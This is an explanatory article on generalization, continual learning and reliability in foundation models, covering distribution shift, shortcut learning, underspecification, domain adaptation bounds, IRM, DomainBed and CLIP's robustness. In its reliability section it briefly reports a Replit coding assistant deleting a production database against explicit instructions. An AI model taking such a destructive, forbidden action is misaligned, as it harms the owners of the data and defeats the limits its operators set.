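# Foundation models in unfamiliar situations: generalization, continual learning and reliability

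## What do generalization, continual learning and reliability mean for a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on very broad data and then used for many purposes, from answering questions to writing software. Some foundation models handle only text, while multimodal ones take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as images, sound, video or robot movements. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early report on the subject, describes the initial training data as extremely diverse and not tied to any particular task, and the data used to adapt a model as heavily dependent on the task.

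A foundation model's training data ends at some date and cannot cover every situation in which people will use the model. Generalization is how well the model handles inputs unlike its training data. Continual learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Reliability is whether people can depend on the model, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

### How developers make a foundation model

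Text enters a model as tokens, short pieces of words that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Images and audio must be converted first. The models in Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) use separate encoders, smaller networks that turn images and audio into the same kind of internal signal as words. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, instead added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to the vocabulary of two open Swiss models, so that a photograph becomes a string of tokens, much like a sentence.

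The longest stage of training is pretraining. The model reads a sequence and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the quantity that this procedure makes small:

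L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the length of the sequence and wₜ is the token at position t. The true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training datasets can be so large because nobody has to label them. Xiaomi trained the smaller of its two models on 48 trillion tokens, 22 trillion of them in a stage that mixed text with images, video and audio. It trained the larger model on 30 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of them in the mixed stage.

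After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but it counts only the probability of the example answer given the instruction.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. In each training step of *MiMo-V2.6*, the model makes sixteen attempts at each of 1,568 prompts, about 25,000 in all. Tests and grading models score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor those that scored better than others at the same prompt. It discards prompts on which all sixteen attempts passed or all sixteen failed, because it has no difference to learn from. This stage cost $2.6 million for the larger model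 and raised its score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. In RL from human feedback, an older and still common variant, the scores come from people's rankings of alternative answers.

### Frozen weights and the context window

After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users do not change them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not alter the weights behind an existing model name and releases updated versions under new names. A model's behaviour can still change slightly, because the software that serves it changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's release date as 1 September 2026 and the end of its training data as June 2026, so its knowledge was about two months out of date at release and became more outdated each day afterwards.

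Developers have to train a model again to change what is in its weights. The first Apertus models came out in September 2025. For the 2026 version, Xu and colleagues continued pretraining from the old weights, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one.

Without further training, a released model can take in only what fits in its context window, the tokens it can refer to while producing its next output. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the data the model learned from. Apertus 1.5 has a window of 262,144 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

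A user can put a manual, a week of correspondence or a few worked examples into the context window, and the model's answers will reflect them. This is called in-context learning. Its effect is lost when the window is cleared, unless the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions) saves something. In many products, the model now writes notes during one conversation, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next. The model then appears to the user to have learned, although its weights have not changed.

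### The assumption behind ordinary testing

The usual way to test a model is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and count how often the model is right on the held-back part. The result predicts performance in use only if training examples, test examples and later real cases all come independently from the same probability distribution, a condition textbooks abbreviate as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls this condition a contract and adds that "deployment often breaks it."

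The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of a program that recognises car models from photographs. Assuming that the data come from a stable distribution is reasonable if all the photographs date from a short period, but the assumption fails if they span decades, because manufacturers keep replacing their cars and the program will not recognise the new ones.

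Accuracy can also fall when only the proportions of the inputs change. Suppose that the car program is right on 98% of daytime photographs and 60% of night ones, and that 95% of the test photographs were taken in daylight. Its test score is 96.1%. If a car park then installs it and half the pictures are taken at night, its accuracy drops to 79%. The program is still as accurate on each kind of photograph as it was before, and the test score was correct for the mixture it was measured on.

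Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Inputs or tasks that would very rarely or never have appeared in the training data are out-of-distribution, or OOD. These are easy to identify for the car program, but not for a model trained on a large part of the public internet. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* says that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution has become unclear with modern language models.

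### Four kinds of shift

If x is an input and y is the right answer, the probability of meeting a particular pair is P(x) · P(y | x), the chance of the input times the chance of the answer given that input. This probability also equals P(y) · P(x | y), and different distribution shifts change different factors in these two products.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat should still be labelled a cat. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) covers a current case, the detection of AI-made pictures. Each new image generator leaves new patterns and artifacts, and the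 ways people edit and share the pictures also change, so detectors keep receiving kinds of fakes that were missing from their training data.

*Changed class frequencies.* In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change, but examples of each class look the same as before. Diagnosis is the standard example, because a disease can become more or less common while still causing the same symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza have a certain cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 1% of patients have influenza, a patient with the cough has about a 7% chance of having it. When 20% of patients have influenza, that chance is about 67%. A model trained when influenza was rare will miss most cases in an epidemic.

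*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and answer, P(y | x). When it happens over time, it is called concept drift. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. The correct answer to the same question has changed, so a model whose training ended before 2023 may well favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Using a model can also cause such a change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model predicts that applicants in Oxford shoes will repay their loans. Once the lender acts on this prediction, applicants buy Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

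A *new task* may come with familiar inputs, as when a program built to tell cats from dogs has to tell white animals from black ones. The same chapter treats this as an extreme concept shift, where there is little better to do than collect new labels and start again. That advice suits a classifier with one fixed task, but a foundation model receives its task in the prompt, so a new task is one more unusual input, which it may handle without retraining. For agents, models that take actions over many steps to reach a goal, the environment can also be new. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts any mismatch between training conditions and conditions of use as OOD, and warns that the label alone does not identify what has changed.

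Real cases mix these kinds, but the distinctions matter because each remedy assumes that something stays fixed. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the pictures would not change, so no method could detect the swap from the pictures alone. Learning a classifier that withstands a change in distribution is impossible without some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one.

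### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take outcomes at the rate at which distribution P produces them, compare the probability that P gives each one with the probability that Q gives it, and average the logarithm of the ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The car program makes a two-outcome example. In the car park, P, day and night each have a probability of 0.5. In the training data, Q, day has 0.95 and night 0.05 (assuming the same mixture as in the test). With natural logarithms,

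KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) = −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83

In the opposite direction, KL(Q‖P) is 0.49. Because the value depends on the order, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a careful author states which distribution comes first.

A standard correction for changed inputs uses the ratio inside the logarithm, P(x)/Q(x), to weight each training example and so correct the proportions of the training data. Here, every night photograph would count ten times. If the training data had no night photographs, Q(x) would be zero for them, and both the weight and the divergence would be infinite. Reweighting couldn't help in that case because there would be no night photographs to weight.

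Researchers apply KL divergence to models as well as to data. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, so the divergence between its output distributions before and after fine-tuning measures how much the training changed its behaviour.

### Three responses to the unfamiliar

Suppose an office assistant built on a foundation model has to use an accounting program released after its training data ended. It may generalize from older programs, which have similar menus and ledgers. It may learn the new program, either for one session by reading the manual in its context window or lastingly if its developers train it further. Or it may recognise that it cannot do the task, and stop or ask someone. The survey by Yang and colleagues divides the research along similar lines, into out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, adaptation to a new domain, and detection of OOD inputs.

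Chen and colleagues formally define continual learning as training a model on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data and distribution. The aim is to keep the sum of the model's losses over all the tasks low, including those it met long ago. Ideally, learning also transfers between tasks, so that old tasks help with new ones (forward transfer) or new ones improve performance on old ones (backward transfer). The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills through training on something new. Researchers describe a tension between stability, which means keeping old abilities, and plasticity, the capacity to acquire new ones. Repeating all of pretraining with fresh data would avoid the problem, but it costs too much to do often.

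Generalization, continual learning and reliability depend on one another. A model that generalizes widely needs to learn less and stop less often. A model that cannot detect when a task is beyond its abilities will present guesses in the same tone as knowledge, so users will not know that it needed to learn more first. Further training can also disturb generalization and reliability. Yang and colleagues report that both supervised and RL fine-tuning have worsened models' estimates of their own uncertainty. If only one of the three is measured, an improvement in it may hide a loss in another.

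### Reliability is not the same as average success

Yang and colleagues define reliability as the capacity to perform intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under distribution shift. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from accuracy. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, it divides reliability into consistency (the same result when the task is repeated), robustness (little loss of performance when conditions vary), predictability (confidence that matches the actual success rate) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong).

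Comparing two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks shows why the separation makes sense. One fails only on refunds in foreign currencies, and always fails on those, so its owner can send them to a clerk and trust the agent with the rest. The other fails at random on one task in ten, so its owner cannot know which results to check. If its failures are independent, it has about a 35% chance of completing ten tasks without a mistake. The average also doesn't show how bad a failure is, since a badly formatted table and a deleted database each count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

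They call their four dimensions "independent of raw capability". This is slightly too strong, since an agent that succeeded every time under every condition would be consistent and robust by definition. But the point holds for any agent that sometimes fails, and a more capable agent can be less dependable than a weaker one.

A foundation model needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. A programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it can get a lot of use from an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. If an assistant with the same error rate issues refunds overnight and nobody checks them, its errors reach customers.

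## Why does a model that passes its tests fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Training lowers a model's average error on the training examples, and using any feature of the input that helps predict the answer will lower it. If most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, green pixels are evidence for "cow", just as horns are. Test photographs held back from the same set also mostly show cows on grass, so a high test score does not show whether the model relies on the animal or the grass. A model that relies on the grass is likely to fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

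### Shape and background: a worked example

Suppose a program has to sort photographs of cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape, as far as the program can detect it, gives the right label 80% of the time, both in training and in use. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label in 95% of the training photographs but in only 10% of the photographs the program sorts in use.

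| Rule | Accuracy on training and held-back photographs | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 80% | 80% |

A developer who compares the two rules on held-back data will choose the background rule, which fails in use. Combining the cues does not help. If their errors are independent, a grassy background multiplies the odds of "cow" by 0.95/0.05 = 19 in training, and a cow-like shape multiplies them by 0.80/0.20 = 4. When the cues conflict, the background outweighs the shape, so the best classifier for the training data gives the same answers as one that ignores shape. When the cues agree, the odds are 76 to 1 and the classifier is 98.7% confident. But in use, both cues are right in 8% of photographs (0.1 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 18% (0.9 × 0.2), so only 31% of these confident answers are correct.

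Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) ran a very similar experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0% on the test set, so the images contained enough information to do far better.

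### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. An overfitted model, by contrast, does badly even on new examples that resemble its training data.

Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category. It could have sorted the training pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, but people expect a model to use it because of what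 they already know about stars and moons.

The rule a network learns depends partly on its design and training. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it could not easily have used position. The usual loss function does little to make a network learn additional evidence once one simple predictor suffices. The usual training methods also favour simple functions, and backgrounds and textures are often simpler to detect than an animal's shape.

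Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. In a test of reasoning about arguments, the language model BERT did better than chance by using cues such as the word "not", and fell to chance when researchers removed them. These systems did generalize, but in ways nobody intended, as do image networks that label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty.

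### Underspecification

In the cow example, the background is the better predictor in the training data, so a training program that works well will find it. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, shape and position fit the training pictures equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They argue that such models can behave very differently after a shift.

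Two epidemic forecasts can fit the same early case counts and predict very different peaks. In the standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from them. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and about 48% with the second. Because both pairs fit the early data equally well, accuracy on that data can't show which is right.

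To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on identical data. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

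The same happened with a medical system that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, yet their performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The probabilities predicted by two of the versions matched actual disease rates about equally well for the familiar cameras, but not for the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also found variation among language models. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

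A model retrained with the same recipe may therefore get the same test score but behave differently in a new hospital. If the problem is underspecification, a better model with the same test score may exist, and the developer can look for it by testing the required behaviour directly. If instead a shortcut improves prediction on the training data, as in the cow example, avoiding it lowers accuracy on the ordinary test.

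### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory offers a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier h that learns from labelled examples in a source domain S, such as the email of existing users, and then has to work in a target domain T, such as the email of a new user. For tasks with two possible answers they proved that

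ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

plus an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.

- ε_T(h) is the error rate in the target domain, the quantity a developer wants to know.
- ε_S(h) is the error rate in the source domain, which ordinary testing estimates.
- d(S, T) measures how different the two domains look to the family of classifiers under consideration. For every pair of classifiers in the family, take the rate at which they disagree on source inputs and the rate at which they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates. Estimating it takes no labels, because two classifiers can disagree whether or not anyone knows the answer.
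- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family could reach.

The bound can be computed for the cow example if the family contains only the two rules in the table. They disagree on 23% of training photographs and 74% of photographs in use, and the difference, 0.51, is half the divergence. The shape rule has the lower combined error, with 0.20 in each domain, so λ = 0.40. The bound for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.96, and its true error is 0.90. The bound for the shape rule is 0.20 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.11, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1, although the rule's true error is only 0.20. The bound holds for both rules, but it is lower for the background rule, which has the higher true error.

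Computing λ here requires labels from the target domain, and a developer who had plenty of those could measure the target error directly. A developer who assumed that λ was close to zero would calculate a limit of 0.56 for the background rule, far below its real error of 0.90. Ben-David and colleagues state that if no classifier in the family does well in both domains, there is no hope of finding a good one for the target by training on the source alone.

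A popular group of methods tries to make the first two terms small by training a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both domains, but this can make λ larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on a number line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly, so λ is 0. Shifting both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions match perfectly, but every point then has one label in the source and the opposite label in the target. The two error rates of any classifier now add up to 1, so λ rises to 1.

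Matching features also does harm when the class proportions differ. Suppose half the source animals are cows but 90% of the target animals are. If the features are matched, a classifier that is perfect on the source will call only half the target animals cows, so it will misclassify at least 40% of the target animals. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states the general result that when label distributions differ, better feature alignment means a worse joint error on source and target.

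### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) changes what training tries to achieve. In the version for known groups, the training program minimizes the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the average over all examples:

minimize over f: max over groups g of R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. If the groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, a classifier that follows the background has an error of 100% on two of them. One that follows shape has an error of 20% on all four, so DRO prefers it.

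This assumes that someone has identified the right groups and that future cases will be some mixture of them. If the groups are the two training sets of coloured digits, following colour gives errors of 20% and 10%, while following the digit gives 25% on both, so minimising the worst-case error still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, such robust training amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the training sets. It prepares a model for other mixtures of the training conditions, but not for a test set in which the correlation between colour and label has reversed.

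Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups. DRO then has nothing left to improve, even though the network still makes errors on new examples from rare groups. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that DRO needed more regularization than usual, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights or stopping training early. With stronger regularization, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

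### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to use the differences between training sets as information about which features to trust. A model that goes by colour should be 80% sure of its answer in the first set of digits and 90% sure in the second. A model that goes by the digit should be 75% sure in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Its practical version minimizes

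Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + c · ‖∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w‖² ], evaluated at w = 1

Here Φ is the model's output, Rₑ is its loss in environment e, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The factor w scales the model's confidence. If a small change in w would lower the loss in some environment, the model's confidence is too high or too low there, and the objective adds a penalty. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set, where ordinary training scored 17.1%.

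This works only if the training data is divided into environments, the misleading correlation varies among them, and the useful relation is the same in all of them and in the future. The proof that invariance carries over to new environments covers linear models and requires more environments for larger models. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

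Other researchers soon found cases where the method failed. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the original IRM code did no better than ordinary training on digits with two possible colours per label, while a network given only grey digits did well. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the practical version of IRM failed most clearly on one of the variants of the digit task where colour was the stable feature and the digit was not.

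### DomainBed: a comparison under equal conditions

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, which means training a model on several domains and testing it on a new one. The results were hard to compare because researchers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, using ordinary training and eight domain generalization methods.

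A central difficulty was choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways, picking the settings that did best on held-back data from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, or on data from the test domain itself. The third is an "oracle" because a real developer would not have that data. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ordinary training and four of the eight special methods. CORAL and MMD both try to match feature distributions across domains.

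| Method | Held-back data from training domains | One training domain left out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method's average accuracy beat that of ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Results on the coloured digits, one of the seven datasets, help to explain why. IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% with settings chosen using the oracle, but they reached only 51.8% and 52.0% with settings chosen using held-back data from the training domains. Colour predicts the label in that held-back data, so validating on it favours models that use colour. This probably led to settings that left IRM's penalty with little effect.

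The result concerns image classification, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that special methods can never outperform their baseline. They attribute the baseline's strength mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, because a model cannot rely on colour if the colours keep changing. Augmentation helps if the developer happens to vary the feature that would have misled the model. Each special method similarly assumes that something will stay the same, and nobody can test that assumption in advance.

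### What broader training data changes

Later research has put more emphasis on the breadth of the training data. The cow example shows why this can work. Suppose the training set also included photographs in which the background is unrelated to the animal, so that it agrees with the label half the time. Once these made up more than a third of the set, the background would agree with the label in less than 80% of all the photographs. Shape would then be the better predictor, and the model would learn to favour it without any special training objective.

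D'Amour and colleagues had already tested a larger network trained on more data. Pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection, it scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs, compared with 75.9% for the smaller ResNet-50. The gap was much wider on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and settings, where the scores were 52.0% and 25.9%. In 2021, OpenAI extended this approach with CLIP, which it trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. However, more data did not fully determine which rule a model learned. The scores of different copies of the JFT-300M model still varied far more on low-contrast images (a standard deviation of 1.9 points) than on ordinary ones (0.1 points). Geirhos and colleagues also warn that size alone does not remove shortcuts, since cows usually stand on grass in very large collections too.

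The special methods have improved less than the volume of research on them might suggest. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed comparison for models with several kinds of input in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They found mostly marginal gains over ordinary training, but a gain of about eight points in diagnosing motor faults.

### What several modalities add

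A second kind of input gives a model another source of evidence and another possible shortcut. Suppose that in training, sound identifies an event correctly 95% of the time and the picture does so 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for background and shape, the best classifier for the training data follows the sound whenever the two conflict. It can pass every ordinary test of audiovisual recognition while relying on sound alone. If the microphone fails or the room is noisy, its accuracy drops even though the picture is clear.

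Geirhos and colleagues cite systems that wrote plausible captions without access to the image, and others that answered questions about a film without being shown it. A developer can check whether a model is ignoring an input by withholding that input, or by swapping the soundtracks of two videos, and seeing whether the answers change.

Unfamiliar combinations are harder to anticipate. A thousand kinds of scene and a thousand kinds of sound make a million possible pairs, so training data that contains every scene and every sound may still contain only a small fraction of the pairs. A model trained only on buses with diesel engines may have learned to recognise them by their noise. If it is then shown an electric bus that hums like a tram, it may label the bus a tram. A check that examined the picture and the sound separately would find nothing unusual, because each is familiar on its own.

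## Do foundation models generalize, or has their training data grown to cover the tests?

OpenAI's CLIP was one of the first models to keep most of its accuracy on pictures that look unlike ordinary test photographs. Researchers disagree about why. CLIP may have learned to handle unfamiliar pictures, or its training pictures may be so varied that few test pictures are unfamiliar to it. If the second explanation is right, foundation models should do much worse on anything rare on the internet.

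### How CLIP classifies pictures

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 images with their captions and compares every image with every caption, which makes about a billion pairs. Training increases the similarity of the true pairs and reduces that of all the others. The model's probability that caption j belongs to image i is

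P(j | i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The loss penalizes a low probability for the true caption of each image and, in the same way, for the true image of each caption.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the predicted class is the one whose caption is most similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", and the temperature τ is 0.01, the odds in favour of "dog" are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Adding a class only requires another caption. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model receives no labelled examples for the task, although its training data probably included many captioned images of dogs.

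The usual test for such classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million photographs that ResNet-50 learned from. It compared even better on "shifted" test sets, whose images differ from those in the original test. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. On seven shifted sets, including these four and ObjectNet, a standard ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

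### Effective robustness

Comparing models by their accuracy on shifted images can mislead about their robustness, because a model that is more accurate on all images will also be more accurate on shifted ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% after a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the shift, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

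They therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They plotted the ordinary and shifted accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models, and on several test sets the points lay close to a straight line (once they had stretched the scales near 0% and 100%). If β is the function that this line describes, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

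Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 60% on the shifted test, and those with 90% typically score 77%. Then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of 15 points and the second has −1. High effective robustness is not enough to make a model useful, since a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a technique raises accuracy on the shifted test.

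In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines for other kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Across 219 models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, models stayed on the line when the researchers changed their size, training time or number of training examples. More data of the same kind made the models more accurate, but no more robust than their accuracy predicted.

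The line does not hold everywhere. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. This resembles the case of the underspecified eye-disease classifiers in the previous section. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. Effective robustness is therefore meaningful only where researchers have checked that a stable line exists.

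Before CLIP, few techniques moved a model far above the line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of them built or trained specifically for robustness. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts (those that use unmodified pictures), and it did not always help. One model trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on a different set of 300 million pictures lost 0.23 points. CLIP's advantage seems to be limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was generally no more robust than corresponding standard models on the other shifts in its benchmark.

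### Language or data?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, the kinds of pictures, the training captions, the captions used as class names, and the loss used to match pictures with captions. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of pictures as the sole cause, because training on random subsets of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged.

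To test the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs and these captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with the usual class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. With the same photographs, learning from captions instead of labels had not made the model more robust.

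In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept a varied set of pictures but removed nearly all the language. They started from a network trained on about 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then taught it to classify the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust. Changing the wording of the class captions, or using other matching losses on ImageNet pictures, did little to improve effective robustness.

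These experiments are good evidence that the choice of pictures matters most. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers train on a varied collection that nobody has labelled. But the training distribution could help in two ways. Varied photographs might teach a model features that also work on sketches, or the collection might already contain sketches.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

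Copies of test pictures in the training data explain little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test sets and found that, in the median set, 2.2% of the pictures had near-duplicates in the training data. Removing those pictures from the test rarely changed the overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. However, a training sketch can be very similar to a test sketch without being a copy.

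In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed these lookalikes from a training set. OpenAI's training data is private, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured similarity by comparing the vectors that an existing CLIP model gave to the pictures. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. The remaining collection was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

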